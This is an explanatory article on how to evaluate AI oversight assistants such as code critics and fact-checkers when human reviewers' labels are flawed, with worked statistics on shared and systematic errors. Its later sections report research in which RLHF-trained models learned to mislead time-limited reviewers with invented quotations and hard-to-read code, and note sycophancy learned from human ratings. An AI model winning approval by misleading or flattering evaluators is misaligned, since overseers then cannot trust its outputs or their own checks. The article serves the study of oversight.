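# Evaluating AI oversight assistants when human judgement is unreliable

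## What an oversight assistant is and where human judgement enters its score

An oversight assistant is an AI tool that helps a person judge the output of an AI system. It may point out bugs in a program, look up the evidence for a factual claim, or argue against another model's answer. The person who makes the judgement, with or without such help, is the overseer. Researchers usually discuss these tools under the headings "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight", and software companies already sell one kind as automated code review. Evaluating an assistant means finding out whether overseers judge better with it than without it. This is difficult because the usual measure is human judgement, which the assistant is supposed to improve.

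*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory called "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's full path starts with the name of that directory. This looks right, but a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" starts with the same characters, so the function would open a file it should refuse. CriticGPT commented that the check was insecure, because an attacker could get round it with a similarly named directory or with a symbolic link (an entry in one directory that leads to a file in another). It recommended Python's commonpath function, which compares whole directory names.

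Suppose a human reviewer reads the comment, agrees and sends the code back. To conclude that the critic helped, someone must judge whether the flaw is real, whether the comment is correct, and what the reviewer would have done alone. This comment is only mostly correct, because commonpath also compares names, so the symbolic link still works unless the code first traces where the link leads. And if the reviewer would have spotted the flaw anyway, the critic added little.

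### Critics, fact-checkers and debaters

CriticGPT is a critic, the simplest kind of assistant. A critic takes a question and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. The automated reviewers that OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub run on programmers' proposed code changes are also critics.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking assistant built at Google DeepMind. The assistant splits a sentence into its separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about whether they support the claim, and then rates each claim and the sentence as a whole. The overseer can see all of this or only part of it, such as the evidence without the ratings.

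In a debate, two copies of a model compete to expose flaws in each other's answers in front of a human judge. With a lone critic, an overseer who cannot check an answer may also be unable to check a criticism of it. Debate addresses this because the other side gains by showing that a criticism is bad. It works only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat this as an open question in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used two other designs in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. One assistant offers several candidate answers with a short rationale for each, and the other divides a task into parts and leaves the overseer the parts on which the model is unsure.

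Oversight assistants all rely on the hope that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify one, but if a second model picks out a few lines as faulty, the lawyer can quickly decide whether they are. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a much smaller case. A one-line change to a live service looked routine, but the automated reviewer flagged it as critical. The change would have broken the service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

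The volume of work to check adds to the problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. People cannot read eight times as much with the same care. Their mistakes also affect more than the item they are rating, because developers train models on human ratings. If raters prefer answers that merely look good, training pushes the model towards producing them.

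### Three places where people enter the evaluation

To score a critic on a set of programs, evaluators need a reference label for each program, which is the judgement the evaluation treats as correct, such as "this function is insecure". People supply most of these labels. Jain and colleagues used an evaluation set in which human raters chosen for their quality had marked each of 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. One of the two test sets in the CriticGPT work contained programs in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem (for the other, people inserted bugs on purpose). Raters' labels include only the flaws that somebody noticed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who describe OpenAI's later code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, acknowledge this limit in one of their tests. It contained only issues that people had already identified,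 so when the reviewer had more time and reported something new, the test could not show whether the new finding was right.

Sometimes an evaluator can do better by using an answer key, a set of reference labels that don't come from the judgement of the overseers in the test. For the file-opening function, the evaluator can easily produce the key by running the function on "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" and seeing whether the file opens.

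People also rate what the assistant produces. The contractors in the CriticGPT work scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed any clear and severe issue, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Companies collect rougher feedback from their users. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Trębacz and colleagues report that at OpenAI, more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive, and programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of comments. These figures measure how people reacted to the comments, and a finding that nobody marked as incorrect may be one that nobody examined. Even when someone does look, a quick reaction is unreliable. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) recalled several occasions when a comment on her own code seemed wrong and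 she found that the reviewer was right only after an hour's digging, so an immediate thumbs-down would have wrongly counted against the tool.

The last place human judgement enters the score is the verdict the overseer reaches with the assistant's help. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which raters judge the factual accuracy of a model's responses, some with the assistant and some without, and researchers compare how often each group is right. This comes closest to measuring what matters in practice. It also measures the overseer and the assistant together, since a sound warning doesn't raise the score if the overseer ignores it, and a wrong warning can lower the score if the overseer accepts it, which is known as over-reliance.

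The same person can supply the judgement in all three places. For example, a reviewer, Ana, might wrongly believe that the "starts with" check is safe. She would label the function as sound in the test set and rate the critic's comment as a false alarm. When reviewing the function with the critic's help, she would overrule the critic and pass the code, in perfect agreement with her own earlier label. Every result would count against the critic, even though it found a real security hole. An assistant that flagged nothing would have done better, and in general the highest score would go to whichever assistant best reproduced Ana's existing opinions.

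Real evaluations separate the roles more than this, though often only partly. McAleese and colleagues used the same pool of contractors to write critiques and to compare them, but made sure that no contractor rated their own. This removes the temptation to favour one's own work, but it does not make up for knowledge the pool lacks, and the researchers noticed that contractors sometimes did not know the Python libraries a task involved. Bridgers describes a more thorough separation, in which the assistant is better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than experts. The experts can then set a standard above both the raters and the assistant, as long as some experts are still better than the assistant.

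### The vocabulary of error

Most terms evaluators use for an assistant's performance come from a single table of counts. Suppose a critic reviews 200 functions, and an answer key shows that 40 of them are insecure.

| | Insecure | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Critic passes it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly flawed. Here it is 40 of 200, or 20%.
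- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly flawed items that the critic flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the critic wrongly flags: 20 of 160, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly flawed: 30 of 50, or 60%.

The same four terms apply to a human reviewer. Precision behaves differently from sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, because it depends on how common flaws are:

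$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

If the same critic reviews 200 functions of which only 8 are insecure, its precision falls from 60% to 20%. It still catches three quarters of the insecure functions (6) and still flags one eighth of the 192 sound ones (24), so only 6 of its 30 flags are correct.

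That fall can decide whether the tool is worth using for the person reading the comments. Trębacz and colleagues calculate a comment's value as the chance that it is correct times the benefit if it is, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is incorrect times the damage of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The average comment then saves 18 minutes at 60% precision but loses 14 minutes at 20%. OpenAI tuned its reviewer to miss somewhat more problems in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many of them.

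Sensitivity is also harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing about the flaws that the critic failed to mention, including any that people missed, while precision requires judging only the comments that the critic made. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), 75% of the comments from the middle tier of GitHub's reviewer pointed to real issues (its precision), and GitHub estimated that this tier caught 61% of the issues in its tests (its sensitivity). The sensitivity estimate can be only as accurate as GitHub's list of the issues in those tests.

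Three more terms describe how mistakes relate to one another. A random error varies from rater to rater, as when a tired reviewer overlooks a misplaced bracket that a colleague would have noticed. Combining many ratings reduces the effect of random errors. If three reviewers each misjudge a function one time in five, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong only about one time in ten. A systematic error is one that raters tend to make in the same direction. If most programmers think that the "starts with" check is safe, asking thirty of them instead of three only makes the wrong answer look better supported. A shared error is one that appears in both the assistant's verdict and the human reference label for the same item. If the critic passes the insecure function and the reference label is also "sound", the evaluation counts the critic's verdict as correct.

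### Checkable tasks and fuzzy ones

How much an evaluator must rely on human judgement depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. People recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, even though they struggle to define what makes it one. The troublesome cases are tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, as the paper argues it is on many research tasks.

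Much of the work on oversight assistants uses tasks that are partly objective and partly a matter of judgement. Bridgers chose fact-checking partly because its answers are arguably more objective than judgements of quality or preference. Even so, raters in the study by Jain and colleagues could call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and the analysis counted both as inaccurate. That rule is reasonable, but a different one could have produced different scores from the same ratings. Similarly, running code can show whether a function opens a forbidden file, but not whether a comment about the function's style was worth a programmer's time. Trębacz found that even very experienced engineers had difficulty assessing comments on code they did not maintain. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks with reliable answers from experts or curated keys, but required only 90% of the labels to be accurate.

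*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a collection of critiques of argumentative positions, is further towards the fuzzy end. Its creators rated the critiques by hand, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on even the short ones, and one person, Emery Cooper, rated almost all of them. They acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. No program can show that Cooper rated a critique wrongly, and a second careful reader could give it a different rating without being mistaken. Sensitivity and precision both depend on there being a fact about which items are flawed, so on a task like this one, the evaluator first has to write down what counts as a flaw and decide whose reading of that rule prevails.

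## How reviewers' mistakes distort an assistant's score

Even after an evaluator defines what counts as a flaw, people have to apply that definition to each answer, and they make mistakes. Those mistakes can greatly lower a good assistant's score.

Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. Human reviewers flag 60 of the flawed answers and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 sound ones, so their sensitivity is 60% and their false-alarm rate is 5%. Assistant X does better on both measures, flagging 90 of the flawed answers and only 18 of the sound ones. The evaluator doesn't know which answers are truly flawed, so they use the reviewers' labels as the reference.

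X's score then depends on how often X and the reviewers flag the same answers. We assume conditional independence, which means that among flawed answers, and likewise among sound ones, X is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the reviewers did. On average, X catches 90% of the 60 flaws that the reviewers caught (54) and 90% of the 40 that they missed (36). It also flags 2% of the 45 sound answers that the reviewers wrongly flagged (0.9) and 2% of the 855 that they passed (17.1). Adding these counts gives the table that the evaluator sees.

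| | Reviewers flag it | Reviewers pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X flags it | 54.9 | 53.1 | 108 |
| X passes it | 50.1 | 841.9 | 892 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Against the reviewers' labels, X appears to have a precision of 51% (54.9 of 108) and a sensitivity of 52% (54.9 of 105), but its true precision is 83% and its true sensitivity is 90%. Thirty-six of its 53 apparent false alarms are real flaws that the reviewers missed, and 44 of its 50 apparent misses are sound answers that the reviewers wrongly flagged.

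X agrees with the reviewers on 89.7% of the answers. A tool that flags nothing would agree with them on 89.5%, because they passed 895 of the 1,000 answers. The scores are so close because X gains little for finding a flaw. The reviewers flagged 60% of the flaws and passed 40%, so each flaw X flags adds only 0.2 agreements on average, while each false alarm removes 0.9. X's 90 real finds add 18 agreements, and its 18 false alarms remove 16.2. With 27 false alarms, X would score 88.9% and rank below the tool that flags nothing, although X would judge 96.3% of the answers correctly and the other tool 90%.

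In automated code review, evaluators often treat the comments that human reviewers left on a code change as the full list of its problems. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew 391 issues from such comments on 200 code changes. They then ran six language models over the same changes and had 80 experienced engineers check the models' comments, which added 1,114 real issues and brought the total to 1,505. Scored against the human comments alone, all 1,114 would have counted as false alarms, and an assistant that reported exactly these 1,505 issues would have had a precision of 26%. The longer list has its own bias, because the five models that Zhang and colleagues later tested had all helped to write it. It also omits any flaw that both the models and the human reviewers missed.

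Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, used human comments alone to score eight models on 350 code changes. In their best set-up, the models raised between 15% and 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised, and Kumar concluded that AI code review was far below the level of human experts. The percentages measure how much of the reviewers' list a model reproduces, but they cannot support the comparison with experts, because the experts wrote the list and would score 100% on it however many issues they had missed.

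### An assistant that copies its reviewers

Assistant Y flags the same 105 answers as the reviewers, including the 45 sound ones, and passes the same 40 flaws.

| | X, in truth | X, scored by reviewers | Y, in truth | Y, scored by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83% | 51% | 57% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 97.2% | 89.7% | 91.5% | 100% |

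Reviewers' mistakes make X score worse than Y on every metric, even though its true performance is better on all of them. An evaluator who relied on the scores would choose Y, which would be useless to these reviewers because it flags only what they would have flagged themselves.

Statisticians who evaluate medical tests know this danger. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference test and got badly wrong results when one test shared the reference's mistakes and the other did not.

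Wrong labels have also distorted comparisons of real models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) ranks 34 image-recognition models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the mislabelled photographs, correcting the labels changed the ranking drastically, and smaller models tended to overtake larger ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the errors in their training labels, or that their developers may have tuned them too closely to the test set. Removing the mislabelled photographs from the whole test set did not change the ranking, so a few wrong labels don't necessarily affect which model ranks higher.

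### The agreement formula

The arithmetic is simplest when half the answers are flawed and the reviewers are right equally often on flawed and sound ones. Call the reviewers' accuracy *h* and the assistant's accuracy *a*, and assume again that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens at rate *ah*. They also agree when both are wrong, at rate (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), because with only two possible labels there is only one way to be wrong. So

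$$\text{agreement} = ah + (1-a)(1-h) = (1-h) + a(2h-1)$$

A perfect assistant, with *a* = 1, scores *h*, and no assistant with independent errors can score higher. The factor 2*h* − 1 shrinks every difference between two assistants.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Score of an 80% accurate assistant | Score of a 90% accurate assistant | Score of a perfect assistant | What a 10-point difference becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
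| 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| 70% | 62% | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Compression also increases the number of answers an evaluation needs. Telling two assistants apart takes about six times as many answers when their scores differ by 4 points as when they differ by 10.

In this simple case, the better assistant still scores higher as long as the reviewers do better than chance. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for AI judges that score other models. With yes/no scores, an unreliable judge still ranks the models correctly if it beats chance and makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model. With three or more levels, such as "sound", "minor flaw" and "serious flaw", these conditions do not guarantee the correct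 ranking.

In the 1,000-answer example, the reviewers' error rates differ between tools. The reviewers endorse 95% of correct verdicts on sound answers but only 60% of correct verdicts on flawed ones, so a tool that finds flaws can score lower than one that flags nothing. They also endorse all of Y's verdicts, right or wrong.

A second formula covers the cases where errors are not independent. With two labels, the assistant and the reviewers disagree whenever one of them alone is wrong. Adding their two error rates counts each shared error twice, though a shared error causes no disagreement. If *s* is the share of answers that both get wrong, then

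$$\text{agreement} = 1 - (1-a) - (1-h) + 2s$$

If the accuracies of the tool and the reference are fixed, each extra percentage point of items that both get wrong (*s*) adds two points to the tool's score. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, works through a case with 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive (the equivalent of flawed). The tool is 80% accurate and the reference 90%. If their errors are independent, *s* is 2% and the tool scores 74%. If the tool repeats all of the reference's mistakes, *s* is 10% and the tool scores 90%, as much as a perfect tool would. A 95% accurate tool with independent errors would score only 86% against the same reference. The 80% accurate tool's true sensitivity is also 80%, but it is measured as 50% if the errors are independent and 94% if they are shared.

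A worthless tool can look fairly good if it repeats the reference's mistakes. Foody also simulated a tool that was no better than a coin toss and repeated every mistake in a reference that was wrong 30% of the time. By the formula, the tool and the reference agree on 80% of items. The tool's Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular measure that should be 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool, was as high as 0.65.

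### More answers and more reviewers

Collecting more unreliable labels narrows the margin of error around an assistant's score but doesn't correct the score itself. With 1,000 answers, X's measured precision of 51% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With 100,000 answers, the margin falls to about 1 point, but measured precision is still 51% and true precision is still 83%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about audits in which people check a sample of a model's answers. If the checkers' labels are treated as the truth, the audit measures how often people approve of the answers, and a bigger sample only measures that rate more precisely. An evaluator who has separately measured the reviewers' error rates can use them to estimate the true figures, though uncertainty about those rates limits the precision of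 the estimate.

The total number of flags may not reveal the reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers miss 40 of the 100 flawed answers and wrongly flag 45 sound ones, so they flag 105 in total, which looks very accurate.

Adding reviewers reduces only random errors. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing any given flaw, independently of the others, a majority vote of nine will miss about 27 of 100 flaws, and a vote of 101 will miss about 2. But if 40 of the flaws are of a kind that no reviewer recognises, a vote of 101 will still miss all 40.

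Researchers have measured how much overlapping mistakes weaken panels of AI judges. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 effective judges in a panel of ten, and shared errors remained when the researchers varied the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed. Human reviewers may overlap more or less than this, but the formula applies to them too.

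Human reviewers can share a blind spot because of how they work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI, of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. An AI reviewer had found an apparent error in one paper's raw code that undermined the paper's core data, and one scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the code. If human reviewers generally do not open the code, ten of them are as likely to miss that error as one.

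Some of the scientists checked such findings with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. This is a sensible way to save time, but the tool may make the same mistake as the AI reviewer it is checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

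### Training on the ratings that later score the assistant

Developers often train an assistant on human ratings and then test it on further ratings from the same people. If the reviewers accept invented citations that look properly formatted, the training labels mark such answers as sound, and training pushes the assistant towards passing them. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the assistant scores higher for passing these answers, even if the test uses different answers from the training. If developers trained X on these reviewers' labels, the 36 real flaws that X catches and the reviewers miss would all count as errors to correct. X would become more like Y, and its measured score would rise.

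The assistant can copy only predictable mistakes. Random errors, such as those a reviewer makes when tired, cannot be predicted from the answer, so they lower the score of a trained imitator too. The assistant can learn systematic errors because they occur with recognisable features of the answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes the result in reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings. These models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to its correctness. The paper attributes this largely to raters who are biased or lack the knowledge or time to judge the answers.

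The effect on a score can be small when the labels are good. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier called Laya scored 90.2% against test labels from the same source as its training labels and 89.6% against labels from an independent labeller. On a second test set, the scores were 95.3% and 94.3%. These gaps are what we would expect if Laya had copied errors from its training labels, but a slightly less accurate independent labeller would also have produced them. The two sets of labels agreed on 97% to 99% of the items, so Laya had few errors to copy.

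An assistant can also share the reviewers' mistakes because it sees the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for disease around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the system was scored against a person's reading of the same image. One commercial system found 92.3% of the diseased sites that people had marked on the same X-rays. In another study, which used a separate three-dimensional scan as the reference, a system from the same family found 47.9%, while clinicians found 65.3%. The studies also differed in their patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap. Hiding the system's output from the human readers would not remove this kind of error, because the readers and the system would both still miss a lesion that does not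 show on the X-ray.

Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate how bad the effect could be. People reading a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the diseased sites that tissue samples confirmed. A system that reproduced such readings and had a reported sensitivity of 90% would find about 26% of those sites. Alkhattab and Bokhary do not offer this figure as a correction, because a real system might notice disease that the readers missed, and a test against the readers' labels cannot show whether it does.

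### When human agreement is good enough

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, checked an AI judge against six people who each labelled 30 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, so the researchers concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people are with each other. Such a check is reasonable and takes only a few hours, but it gives little evidence about errors that the judge and the people share. In the 1,000-answer example, a second reviewer with the same error rates and independent mistakes would agree with the first on about 87% of answers. By that standard, X would pass with 89.7% agreement, and deserve to, but Y would pass with 100% even though it repeats all of the first reviewer's mistakes.

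Agreement with reviewers is most trustworthy as a measure when they are clearly more accurate than the assistant. If reviewers are 95% accurate and an assistant is 80% accurate, with independent errors, they disagree on 23 answers in every 100, and the assistant is wrong on 19 of those. Raising its agreement with the reviewers will then nearly always mean improving it. *TamilEOT* (2026), which concerns software that detects when a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn, is an example. It estimates that its test labels are 97.1% accurate and notes that a score much above that would mean agreeing with labelling errors. Its best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not what limited its score. X, by contrast, is more accurate than the reviewers. They disagree on 103 answers, and X is right about 80 of them.

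Evaluators can also check the reviewers' flags and score the assistant only against the correct ones. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) measures how many human-raised concerns automated reviewers also raise about changes to the files that instruct AI coding agents. The researchers first checked the human comments and found only 25 of 1,987 to be false. If the evaluator in the 1,000-answer example removed the reviewers' 45 wrong flags, X would match 54 of the remaining 60, which is its true sensitivity of 90%. This works only if the flaws that people caught are no easier for the assistant to find than those they missed, which is doubtful when obvious flaws are easy for everyone. Removing the wrong flags doesn't correct the precision estimate, because the 36 flaws that X alone found would still count as false alarms.

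Sometimes an evaluator wants to measure human opinion itself. If a company wants to know whether programmers find a critic's comments clear, it can learn this directly from the programmers' ratings.

An assistant that is less accurate overall than the reviewers can still be useful if it catches flaws they miss, but scoring it against their labels counts those catches as errors.

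## Why unaided overseers make mistakes

The reviewers in the 1,000-answer example missed 40 of the 100 flawed answers. Whether more reviewers would have found those flaws depends on why the first ones missed them. A colleague will often catch errors caused by tiredness, time pressure or careless reading, because these are mostly random. Reviewers make systematic errors when they lack a piece of knowledge, trust long and confident answers, or favour answers that match their own views, and their colleagues tend to repeat these errors.

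### Errors that differ between reviewers

One way to measure random error is to have two groups of experts judge the same work separately. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014. Two committees independently decided whether to accept the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The conference repeated the test in 2021 with 10% of its submissions. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again.

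Those two figures imply that each committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers. Two committees that each accepted 23% at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the experts disagreed somewhat less often than chance would predict. If every paper had a correct decision, and the committees erred independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 13% of the time. That estimate leaves out any flaw that both committees overlooked, because it would not have caused them to disagree. It also counts differences of taste as errors, though a borderline paper may have no correct decision.

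Haste may bias reviewers towards generosity as well as adding noise to their judgements. In the 2014 experiment, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, less confident and more generous, though people who submit late may simply be more lenient. The pressure on reviewers has grown since. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020.

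Random errors shrink when evaluators pool their judgements. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers which of two documents was better. Individual lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pooling about 17 judgements for each pair of levels on each task produced rankings whose correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908, where 1 is perfect. Independent errors would produce roughly this result, since a majority of 17 people who are each right 66.9% of the time is right about 93% of the time.

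Pooling helped much less when lawyers scored each document against a written list of criteria, with a correlation of only 0.150. The lists may have measured something other than the qualities the researchers varied, a problem that more scores would not fix.

### Errors that reviewers share

The lawyers' success is less impressive than it looks, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse which document was longer, then asked lawyers to judge the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, a lawyer would have been right only about 56% of the time.

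The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it. Length may also reflect quality, since dealing with every exception takes more space. But the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut, since they spent a median of under two minutes on each comparison. If so, pooling their votes made the shortcut look like an expert consensus.

The same uncertainty affects simpler statistics about length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people comparing Hindi responses for relevance chose the longer one 85.6% of the time, but the longer responses may have been more relevant. The evidence of length bias is stronger for the AI judges, because when people rated two responses as equal and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time.

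Removing a preference for length can do harm too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also made the reward worse at predicting what people preferred, and failures more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

Mistakes caused by an answer's confident tone are easier to identify, because researchers can check the answer against the facts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

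Raters also reward agreement with their own views. Models trained on such ratings become sycophantic, telling users what they already believe. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of human preference data from Anthropic in which responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

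Some of these errors cancel out when several people with opposing views rate the same answer. This doesn't happen when users rate the answers to their own questions, because the only person rating each answer is the one whose views it repeats.

Missing knowledge can cause random or systematic errors. Reviewers who don't know a fact may guess, which produces random errors. The errors are systematic when the wrong answer looks right to everyone who lacks the fact, as the "starts with" check does to programmers who have never thought about similarly named directories. Tiredness can also cause systematic errors. Shah and colleagues suggest, though they did not measure it, that tired or unmotivated raters fall back on the rule that longer is better.

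### Training a model to win approval

Systematic errors matter more once developers train a model on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a reward model that predicts people's ratings, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of the danger.

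The study used two tasks. In QuALITY, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words), so most people could not have finished them in that time. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. In APPS, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could run their own tests, while the answer key used an average of 34 tests per problem.

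For QuALITY, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. They had too few ratings to do the same for programming. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They then compared results on 250 questions per task before and after training.

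| | QuALITY, specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All outputs that people misjudged, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All outputs that people misjudged, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

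Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. According to the paper's summary, false positives (wrong outputs that people accepted) rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points; in relative terms, people accepted about 60% more wrong outputs on each task. The share of wrong outputs they caught fell from 59% to 35% on QuALITY with the specific reward, and from 70% to 52% on APPS.

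The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance, since people guessing at random between the two answers would have been wrong half the time. Something must have led people towards the wrong answer, and a majority vote would not reliably have corrected their mistakes.

Wen and colleagues found that, on QuALITY, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing, and it no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. On APPS, it wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so people relied on their own simple tests. One program passed all of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

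### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this effect. During training on QuALITY, the code cut each passage to a short opening extract. GPT-4o judged that more than 86% of these extracts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could not reward a correct answer over a plausible one. Training a model this way can teach it to give convincing answers but is unlikely to teach it to give correct ones.

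Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result, in which reward rose while correctness fell. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full passages, and the new model or the new prompts may explain why correctness stopped falling.

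The critics tested only the general reward on QuALITY and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. They found milder problems on APPS, such as a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense code.

In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They also point out that they never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive people, and that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. The critics answer that the paper never mentions these choices, but they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

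The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models as misleading as the experiment found, but the finding about human reviewers still stands. Under a time limit, they accepted far more wrong answers from one model than from another on the same questions. An evaluator who has measured reviewers' error rates on one model's answers therefore cannot assume that the rates will be the same for the next model.

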